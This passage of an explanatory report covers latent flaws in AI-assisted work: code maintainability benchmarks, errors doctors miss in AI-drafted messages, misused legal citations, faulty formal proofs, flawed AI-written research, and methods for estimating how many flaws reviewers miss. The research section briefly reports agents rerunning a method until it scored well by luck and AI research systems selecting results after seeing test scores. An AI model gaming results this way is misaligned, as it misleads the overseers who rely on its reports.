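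Core contributors, the 25% who had been most active beforehand, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. Pull requests needed 2.4% more follow-up commits to meet the project's standards.

Xu and colleagues treat this rework as a measure of technical debt, but it took place before the code was merged. Problems fixed during review do not become debt in the main codebase, and more rework could mean worse submissions, stricter review or both. The study also could not observe who used Copilot, and the 2021 version suggested short pieces of code. The findings are better evidence that work shifted towards reviewers than of the later cost of maintaining accepted code.

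### When other developers extend the code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether code written with AI is harder to maintain. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to 75 new participants, who had to extend them without AI.

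| | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality afterwards (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Made an already complex method worse | 55% | 31% |
| Removed a complex method | 20% | 9% |

Neither the difference in time nor the difference in quality was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. With 75 people, the experiment had only about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect, so it is weak evidence against a modest penalty, though good evidence against a very large one.

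The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Participants worked on one small application and extended it once, and several complained that the task was too simple. A developer can probably find every copy of a rule in a codebase that small, so the experiment provides little evidence about duplicates scattered across a large system or the effects of many rounds of changes.

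### Agents that build on their own work

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as both authors and maintainers of code. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage, then has to extend its own code to meet new requirements in each later stage. It starts each stage without the earlier conversation, much like a developer who is new to the project.

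In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes the rules for Python directly into its search code passes the first stage but has to rewrite much of that code later, while one that gives each language its own component can add a component for each new language.

The benchmark measures two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match a list of wasteful patterns. *Erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function *f* receives a mass:

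mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of a program's mass that is in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines apiece have a combined mass of 200. A program with all eleven functions would have an erosion of 50%.

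Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The average cost per stage rose 2.2-fold from the first stage to the last. Some of that increase may come from larger programs and harder requests. To isolate the effect of poor structure, researchers would have to give agents the same late request with a clean version of the program.

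Orlanski and colleagues also scored 473 Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public results page, has scores for newer models.

| | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 473 projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Average of agents in the original study | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 0.50 | 0.24 |
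| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Newer models write less redundant code, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting writes less of it than the human average. Complexity is still more concentrated in the models' code than in the human projects. The effort setting matters as much as the choice of model, but Opus 5.5 cost about four times as much per stage at extra-high effort. The page gives only averages, so it is unclear whether newer models' code still gets worse from stage to stage.

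The comparison with human code is rough because the human projects are mostly established, with maintainers who clean them up, while the agents wrote new programs and nobody asked them to tidy the code. The list of wasteful patterns was also based partly on agents' known habits, so it may leave out patterns more typical of people.

Asking for clean code with a prompt that listed patterns to avoid lowered initial erosion by 34% to 58% in three GPT models. Quality then improved over the stages with GPT-5.4, but the other two models' code still declined. The share of stages the models fully solved fell by 2.4 percentage points on average.

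### From untidy code to higher costs

Teams do not adopt AI at random. Sawada and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41% in projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. A team may adopt it because they are about to build many new features, which add complexity whoever writes them. Comparing code within the same project avoids some of this problem, but developers still choose which tasks to give an agent. If they give agents routine, self-contained tasks, the agents' files will need fewer changes for that reason alone.

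The link between code smells and cost is also uncertain. Borg and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which files with more smells had higher maintenance costs and more defects. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the quality score used in that research and in the experiment. Smells may also be common in files with complicated functions, and those files would be expensive to maintain anyway. In the experiment, people who extended AI-assisted code made a complex method worse more often, but they were not measurably slower.

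A total count of problems doesn't show the large differences in what they cost. An unused variable may waste a few seconds of a reader's time, while the second refund function could mislead customers for months. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tools do not detect poor architecture, so the half a million problems they found may not include the most expensive ones.

The follow-up periods are also short. Fewer than 5% of the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked were more than nine months old. Technical debt can take years to cause trouble, for instance when the people who remember a design have left. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned comparison that would address several of these weaknesses. The researchers will return projects to their state before a past human fix, have agents solve the same issue, and compare the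 technical debt in both versions across releases. They have published the design but no results yet.

### If AI also does the maintenance

AI could make up for messier code by speeding up later changes. In the first phase of Borg and colleagues' experiment, participants had to extend an existing application, which is a maintenance task. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter for those with an AI assistant than for those without. The participants with AI had chosen it because they preferred working with it, so the groups were not randomly assigned.

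A rough calculation shows that the savings from AI-generated code depend heavily on whether AI also helps maintain it. Suppose maintenance makes up 70% of the total cost of software, an estimate by Boehm that Rahman and colleagues cite, and AI cuts the cost of writing the first version by 30%. This saves 9% of the total. If people then maintain the code by hand, a 13% rise in maintenance costs cancels the saving. If AI also cuts the cost of each maintenance task by 30%, the code could need 61% more maintenance before the team lost money.

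Borg and colleagues' results do not rule out a 13% penalty, because the upper end of their interval, 38 minutes, is 22% of the median time for code written without AI. A 61% penalty looks much less likely for small applications like theirs.

In the projects that Sawada and colleagues studied, people did most of the maintenance on files that agents had created, making 83% of the later commits to those files. Agents made the other 17%.

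## What do latent flaws look like in medicine, law, mathematics and research?

A programmer can at least run a test suite, but a doctor checking a drafted reply or a judge reading a brief has no similar tool, so the check depends on the reader's knowledge and available time. The flaws also differ by field, and ruling one out can take anywhere from a minute to weeks of a specialist's work.

### Medicine: the missing warning

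Suppose a patient asks which painkiller to take for a sore calf after a long flight, and an AI-drafted reply names a suitable drug and the right dose. Every sentence in the reply is true, but it doesn't mention that pain in one calf after a flight can be a sign of a blood clot, or that a doctor should see the patient that day. To notice the omission, the doctor who signs the reply has to go beyond checking the draft and consider what else could cause the pain.

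In a simulation described in Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, errors in the drafts tended to come more from misjudging how urgent a situation was than from wrong medical facts. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice something that is absent. It also reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so human review can work well on some medical text.

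Expert review worked poorly in the best-known experiment with planted errors. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care doctors to answer 18 simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited.

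In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) recorded what doctors did with ordinary drafts, without planting errors in them. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and by telling the model how to revise its draft.

| | From scratch | Editing a draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
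| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Mean time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Mean time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Harmful ratings from other doctors | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 144 drafts the surgeons could edit directly, they sent 110 unchanged. Nearly all the time saved came from these, because editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer from scratch. A clinic using AI drafts therefore saves more time when its doctors leave more of them unchanged.

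Some of the errors the surgeons corrected were obvious to a specialist. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and another told them to fast for six hours when two were enough. The surgeons left other errors in. One kept the advice to wait a week before washing the hair, although they would have said two weeks, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues treat this as automation bias. The study had no independent list of errors, so the number the surgeons missed is unknown.

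Even so, other surgeons who rated the answers without knowing their origin considered the AI-assisted ones more accurate, more complete and less harmful. Length may explain part of the difference. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters. One of them, replying to a patient who asked about blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery, said only to follow the doctor's instructions.

#### What happens in working clinics

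Doctors in real clinics appear to be choosier than participants in simulations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used. This may be because a busy doctor can ignore a draft, whereas a simulation participant has been asked to work with it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined which of 1,570 drafts doctors at Stanford Health Care chose to use. The doctors used 132. An AI checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one, so the doctors were filtering out bad drafts. They were best at avoiding conspicuous errors, such as an incomplete answer, the wrong patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting. A few subtler errors were slightly more common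 in the drafts they used, including failing to send the patient for urgent care and omitting advice on when to seek help.

This is the selection effect again, with doctors doing the selecting instead of tests, but the evidence for it is weak. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so each of these increases rests on a few cases at most. The checker was also unreliable. Its labels exactly matched a physician's on only half of the 100 messages that both labelled.

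#### Counting errors in clinical notes

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, raise the same measurement problem. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) searched notes from three commercial scribes for errors. AI systems proposed 13,678 candidate errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. The error rate was 24.8% after excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient record would normally have supplied.

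When Fox and colleagues then changed only the reviewing model's instruction, the share of candidates it confirmed ranged from 9.3% to 79.0%. With the same strict instruction, one model family flagged 27.8% of the sampled notes and the other 54.8%. If a hospital compares two scribes by their published error rates, the difference could easily come from the review instructions.

### Law: the real case that says something else

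An invented case citation is one of the easier flaws to check. It gives a case name, volume and page, which anyone with a legal database can look up in about a minute. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief on 1 March 2023 that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find them. In June the judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

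This check does not catch a real case cited for something it does not say. Suppose the subscription company's opponent in a lawsuit files a brief stating that a seller must refund unused months after a cancellation. The brief cites a real decision and quotes it word for word, but the quoted sentence comes from the judge's summary of the customer's argument, which the judge rejects two pages later. The case name, page and quotation all match the database. To find the flaw, a reviewer must read the decision and have enough legal training to tell a summary from a ruling. The reviewer must also check that no higher court has since overturned the decision.

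Legal research tools that search a database before answering reduce invented citations more than they reduce real citations that don't support the claim. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. By this definition, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, and many of the bad answers linked to a genuine case. The tools date from 2024, so the rates are probably out of date, but the distinction between a citation that exists and one that supports the claim is still useful.

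Court records are a poor guide to how common the two flaws are. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about AI hallucinations in court filings. It had several hundred entries by the end of 2025, most involving invented cases and fewer involving misrepresented ones. But a filing enters the database only after someone has caught the problem and a court has written about it. Lawyers also stretched precedents before AI, so a judge who finds a misused case may blame poor advocacy and never ask whether AI was involved.

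In litigation, unlike most kinds of review, an opponent has a strong reason to find mistakes. This protection is lost when the other side does not respond or cannot afford a lawyer, and private legal advice never has it. It can also fail in court, as it did in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case in which a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. The appeals court threw out the order in 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. A misdescribed real case could get into an order the same way.

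### Mathematics: one false step, or the wrong theorem

A proof fails if any step is wrong, and the wrong step may look like all the others. A classic false proof is meant to show that all horses in any group have the same colour. The claim holds for a group of one. Now suppose it holds for every group of *n* horses, and take a group of *n* + 1. Leave out the first horse, and the remaining *n* share a colour. Leave out the last, and the remaining *n* do too. The two sets overlap, so all *n* + 1 horses have the same colour.

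The step from *n* horses to *n* + 1 is valid for every *n* from 2 upwards. It fails only from one horse to two, because then the two sets have no horse in common. Readers look for the mistake because the conclusion is absurd. When a conclusion is plausible, they have no such warning and must test each step against its smallest and strangest cases. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. The theorem is true, but the proof contained a false step that Percy Heawood found only 11 years later.

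Flaws are harder to detect in fluent AI proofs. Zhou and colleagues observed in short problems that a strong model that makes an early mistake tends to reason consistently from it. In a longer proof, the same tendency means that the later pages give a reader little reason to suspect an error.

#### What a computer can check

A proof assistant removes most of this work. In Lean, the most widely used one for new mathematics, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Lean would immediately reject the horse proof. A reader no longer has to follow the argument, however long, but still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. In the notation used earlier for software, the computer confirms that *P* ⊨ *S*, and people have to decide whether *S* is the right specification.

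A problem by Paul Erdős that AI solved in January 2026 shows how easily a statement can go wrong. It concerns factorials, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For a small positive ε and a constant *C*, are there infinitely many whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* and *b* both at least ε*n*, such that

*a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)! and *a* + *b* > *n* + *C* log *n*?

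As worded, Erdős Problem #728 is trivial. If *b* = *n*, both products become *a*! *n*!, which divides itself. The second condition then requires only that *a* be larger than *C* log *n*, which is true for every large *n*. A Lean proof of this statement would be correct but worthless. Mathematicians concluded that Erdős must have meant *a* and *b* to stay clearly below *n* as well, at most (1 − ε)*n*. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts how GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs, then solved that version.

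The formal language can also introduce errors. When Lean works with non-negative whole numbers, it defines 3 − 5 as 0. Without the second condition above, (*a* + *b* − *n*)! would therefore become 0!, which is 1, whenever *a* + *b* is less than *n*. The divisibility would again hold automatically, since *a*! *b*! always divides *n*! in that case. A mathematician who knew the problem well but not Lean could read the formal version and miss the error.

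AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a Lean proof made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Lean's standard library, Mathlib, has a formal version of it that fits on a few lines:

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

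Each condition needs a reason. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so the library assigns a value by convention and the statement excludes that point. If a careless author had also required the real part of *s* to be greater than 1, the statement would be vacuously true, because the zeta function has no zeros there, and Lean would accept a short proof.

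For a famous problem, many people will read those lines and the definition of ζ behind them, but an obscure lemma that an agent has both stated and proved may have no human reader. An author can add an axiom that assumes the difficult part, so the reader should also use Lean to list the axioms that the proof depends on, which takes seconds.

### Research: the result that would not hold up

Three flaws are common in empirical papers, whoever writes them, and none of them needs to leave a mark on the finished text.

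One latent flaw in research is leaked test data, which occurs when examples used to test a model were also in its training data. If a model solves 60% of new problems and all of those it has already seen, and 30% of the test has leaked, it scores 72% (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60%). That score doesn't look suspicious in a table. To find the leak, an expert has to compare the test data with the training data, and a paper rarely includes either.

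Selective reporting is even harder to detect, because the evidence is in the experiments that the paper leaves out. A researcher who tests 20 useless ideas at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success (1 − 0.95²⁰). An AI agent can run 20 experiments in an afternoon. Similarly, some agents in Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment research reran a method until it got a lucky score.

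Finally, a paper may draw a broader conclusion than its experiment supports, such as a claim about language models in general based on a test of one small model on one task. The paper contains all the evidence of this flaw, but a reader has to know the field well enough to think of the comparison that would have changed the result.

An AI-written paper with a latent flaw has already passed peer review. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada and colleagues (2025) report submitting three papers written entirely by their AI system to a machine learning conference workshop. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. When the researchers checked the work themselves, they could inspect the code, where they found that the training and test data overlapped.

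In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran controlled experiments to test whether two open-source AI research systems would leak data, choose convenient benchmarks, misuse metrics or select results after seeing the test scores. Several of these problems appeared, and checkers who had the code and full logs detected them far more reliably than those who had only the paper. When a journal gives reviewers only the PDF of an AI-written paper, they lack the most useful evidence for detecting these problems.

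### When the experts disagree

Whether a study was worth doing is partly a matter of judgement, unlike factual questions such as whether test data has leaked. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experts agree on such judgements, using proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

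| Preferences compared | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final benchmark: also a gap of at least two points | 77% |

When researchers working alone compared two proposals for the same question, they agreed little more often than chance. To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which a confident researcher had a clear favourite. Even on these, they estimate that other researchers agreed with that choice 77% of the time. The estimate is rough, and may be slightly low, because it often combines scores from two different people. Agreement was 83% on pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

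In the recorded discussions, 32% of disagreements arose because a researcher had misread the proposal, the text had confused both researchers, or one did not know about earlier work. More careful reading or a literature search could resolve most of these. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. More care would not settle those disagreements before someone had done the research.

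AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. Almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best on general benchmarks for AI agents. With 92 pairs, guessing gives anything from about 40% to 60%, so the ranking of the models means little.

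Models do badly on TASTE partly because they misunderstand the task. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to concentrate on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. A low score on TASTE therefore does not always mean that a model judges research poorly.

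TASTE also measures preference, which is a weaker standard than ground truth. The proposal that most researchers like may still fail, and 10 researchers from two organisations may share the same biases. The 53% is probably the more practical figure for anyone who supervises AI research. It suggests that one expert's opinion of an ordinary proposal is a poor predictor of the next expert's, so a single reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the plan is good.

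### The cost of a check and the delay before harm

The fields differ most in how much a check costs and how long a missed flaw stays hidden. The entries below are rough estimates.

| Flaw | What a check takes | When a missed flaw is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Warning missing from a medical message | Minutes, with the patient's record open | Hours to months, or never if the patient recovers anyway |
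| Invented legal citation | About a minute | Days or weeks, if an opponent looks it up |
| Real case that does not support the claim | Minutes to hours of reading | At a hearing or on appeal, or never |
| False step in an ordinary proof | Days to months of a specialist's time | Often years |
| Formal statement that says the wrong thing | Minutes to days, depending on the definitions | When someone tries to use the theorem |
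| Leaked data or selective reporting | Hours with the code and logs, and much longer without them | When another team tries to repeat the result, often years later |

Even brief checks can take a lot of time in total. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at one rural health system, in which AI-generated answers often differed from what clinicians would have written. Two extra minutes of checking per conversation would add up to almost 4,900 hours. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which heavy editing defeats the purpose of the drafts but sending them unedited can harm patients.

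A long delay also makes it harder for reviewers to learn from what they miss. A lawyer who cites an invented case usually hears about it from the court, but the doctor who approved the reply about the sore calf may never hear that the patient went to a different hospital with a clot.

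## How often do reviewers catch latent flaws, and how can the misses be counted?

A missed flaw leaves no record, so a company does not know its reviewers' catch rate. Reviewers who found 30 flaws in a billing system have a catch rate of about 90% if the system contained 33 flaws and 30% if it contained 100.

Engineers have three ways to estimate how many flaws reviewers miss. Researchers can also measure catch rates in experiments where they know the flaws in advance. These rates have ranged from 8% to 98%, so the details of each experiment matter.

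### Planting flaws

Suppose the subscription company plants 20 flaws in its billing code before a review. The reviewers find 12 of them, along with 30 natural flaws that nobody planted. They have caught 12 of 20 seeded flaws, or 60%. If they caught the natural flaws at the same rate, then

total natural flaws ≈ 30 / (12/20) = 50

and about 20 natural flaws remain in the code. Biologists count animals in the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a new catch carries the mark. According to Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Mills brought the idea to software testing in 1972.

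With only 20 seeded flaws, chance alone makes the estimate rough. Finding 12 of them is compatible with a true catch rate of 36% to 81%, which puts the number of natural flaws between about 37 and 83. Seeding more flaws narrows this range.

It does not solve a more serious problem, which is that seeded flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite this objection from Musa and colleagues, who argued in 1984 that engineers struggle to plant defects like those that occur naturally. If the reviewers catch 60% of the seeded flaws but only 30% of the natural ones, then the 30 natural flaws they found are out of 100, and 70 remain rather than the 20 estimated from the seeded catch rate.

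This is hard to avoid with latent flaws, because whoever plants a flaw has to think of it first, and many latent flaws exist because nobody thought of the case. A programmer can put a wrong sign in the refund formula in a few seconds. But to plant the flaw that affected cancelled customers, the programmer would have to know that code in another file sets their price to zero.

One remedy is to plant real past mistakes in the work under review. Briand and colleagues studied documents planted with defects that the original writers had made or that later development had exposed. But any collection of past mistakes lacks the best-hidden flaws, because no one has found them.

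### Comparing two reviewers

A team can also estimate the total without planting anything. Suppose Maya and Tom review the same code without talking to each other. Maya finds 24 flaws, Tom finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Tom therefore found half of Maya's flaws. If he found half of all the flaws, his 20 imply a total of 40:

total flaws ≈ 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

One reviewer found 24 flaws and the other found 20, including 12 that both found, so together they found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different flaws. The Lincoln–Petersen estimator, which comes from wildlife research, gives an estimated total of 24 × 20 / 12 = 40, so about eight remain. It assumes that the reviewers work independently and that each reviewer is equally likely to find any of the flaws.

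Latent flaws violate the assumption that all flaws are equally hard to find. For example, a program might have 50 visible and 50 latent flaws, and two reviewers might each catch 90% of the visible flaws and 10% of the latent ones, as in the earlier comparison of an older and a newer model.

| | Visible | Latent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 45 | 5 | 50 |
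| Found by both | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Found by at least one | 49.5 | 9.5 | 59 |
| Missed by both | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

The estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 flaws. The reviewers have found 59 and missed 41, but the estimate implies that they missed only about two. It is too low because nearly all the overlap between their lists comes from easy flaws, and a large overlap makes the search look almost complete.

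The size of the error follows from how much the flaws differ. If *p* is the chance that a reviewer finds a particular flaw, and both reviewers have the same chance, then on average, roughly,

estimated total / true total = (mean of *p*)² / mean of *p*²

The mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 only if all flaws are equally easy to find. In the example, it is 0.25 / 0.41, or 0.61.

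Shared blind spots have the same effect. Suppose Maya and Tom learned the job from the same person and never think about cancelled accounts. The code could contain another 40 flaws involving cancelled accounts, and their lists would still give a total estimate of 40. Two instances of one AI model are an even clearer example of reviewers with shared blind spots.

Other errors push the estimate up. If Maya concentrates on security and Tom on performance, their lists overlap less than chance would predict, and the estimate is too high. False alarms also raise it. If six of Maya's 24 reports are wrong and Tom does not repeat them, the correct calculation is 18 × 20 / 12, which gives 30 flaws instead of 40. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) measured this inflation in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis by estimating how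 often one file uses a definition or result from another and comparing the estimate with a complete record. When 82% of the matches from a text search were correct, the estimate was 1.22 times the true number, which is 1 divided by 0.82.

Teams also have to recognise when two reports describe the same flaw. In the data that Briand and colleagues used, inspectors often found the same defect in different places and described it differently, so two people merged the lists by hand. If Maya and Tom's team failed to match two of the 12 shared flaws, the estimate would rise from 40 to 48.

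#### How the estimates perform

Eick and colleagues, who first applied this method to software inspections in the early 1990s, did not know the true number of defects. The inspectors they asked found the estimates plausible. Their judgment is a weak test for latent flaws, because an inspector's impression of a document comes largely from the flaws they noticed.

In a better test, Briand and colleagues used results from software professionals at NASA who had inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. They grouped the results into every possible team of two to six inspectors and estimated the total number of defects from each team's findings. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to be useful, and for teams of three, even the best method was typically 27% below the true number. They recommend a method that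 allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but it needs data from several inspectors, and many code changes have only one or two reviewers.

El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) are more positive about small teams in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*. In their simulations, an estimate from two inspectors worked well when its assumptions held. The example with 50 latent flaws shows why that condition matters. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* reports a study of naturally occurring defects in requirements documents from a university course. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped to decide whether a document needed another inspection.

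A team can therefore use the method to learn that a review was poor. If two careful people find almost entirely different flaws, many more probably remain. But a large overlap is not good evidence that few latent flaws are left.

### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose the company picks 300 approved changes at random, examines each one closely and finds no flaws. The true rate may still be above zero. If a share *p* of all changes are flawed, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

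*p* = 3 / *n*

If a company audits 300 changes and finds no flaws, the upper limit on its flaw rate is about 3 divided by 300, or 1%. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A company with a 1% flaw rate would still get a clean audit about once in 20 tries. If the company merges 1,000 changes a month, the clean audit is compatible with almost ten flawed changes every month. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would have to audit 3,000 changes without finding a flaw, which takes 1,500 hours at half an hour each.

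The rule also assumes that the audit finds every flaw in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that a report of zero side effects means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, if code auditors catch only 10% of latent flaws, the limit for those flaws becomes 3 / (0.1 × 300), or 10%. Auditors who repeat the original review will probably miss the same flaws, so the audit needs a stronger method, such as attacking the running program or testing it under load.

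### Programmers who check a coding agent's work

An experimenter who controls the flaws can measure the catch rate directly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers notice a defect when nothing signals it. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Without telling them, the researchers arranged for the agent's code to be correct in two tasks and to contain a silent defect in another two. In the other two, a visible defect made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem.

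Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. They had to pass the automatic checks before submitting their work, but they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. The rate varied widely by task.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved |
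|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merges two classes if one starts when the other ends | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance lists | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
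| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

The timetable defect was a one-character error in which the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". If one program contained many flaws with this mix of catch rates, the differences between the rates would make an estimate of the total from two independent reviewers about 22% too low.

#### Where the checks went wrong

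Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Saw output that exposed the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

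Few people skipped checking altogether. The most common mistake was to check without a particular error in mind, for instance by asking the agent whether its code was correct. In the billing task, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Counting every defect that participants noticed, including the four they failed to fix, raises the catch rate from 39% to 45%.

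Participants who missed a defect usually did not suspect it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they resolved the defect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, but their confidence hardly fell on the next three. A team therefore cannot find its missed flaws by asking reviewers which approvals they feel unsure about.

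Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Their ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they did not. The rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Earlier research that Briand and colleagues cite was also more encouraging about self-assessment. Inspectors estimated what share of a document's defects they had found, and the median error was zero, though the median can be zero even when there are large errors in both directions.

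Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Noticing a defect adds time because the person then has to repair and retest the code. The study also did not assign people to work quickly or slowly, so it cannot show whether five more minutes of reading would have caught the rest. Participants spent a larger share of their time without typing when they resolved a defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs of a successful check.

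#### Skill, practice and recent failures

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But only seven of the 36 participants called themselves advanced, and they had two silent defects each, so the true rate for programmers like them could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Participants rated their own skill, and none of the categories corresponds to a senior engineer with years of experience in one system. How often participants used AI agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects they resolved.

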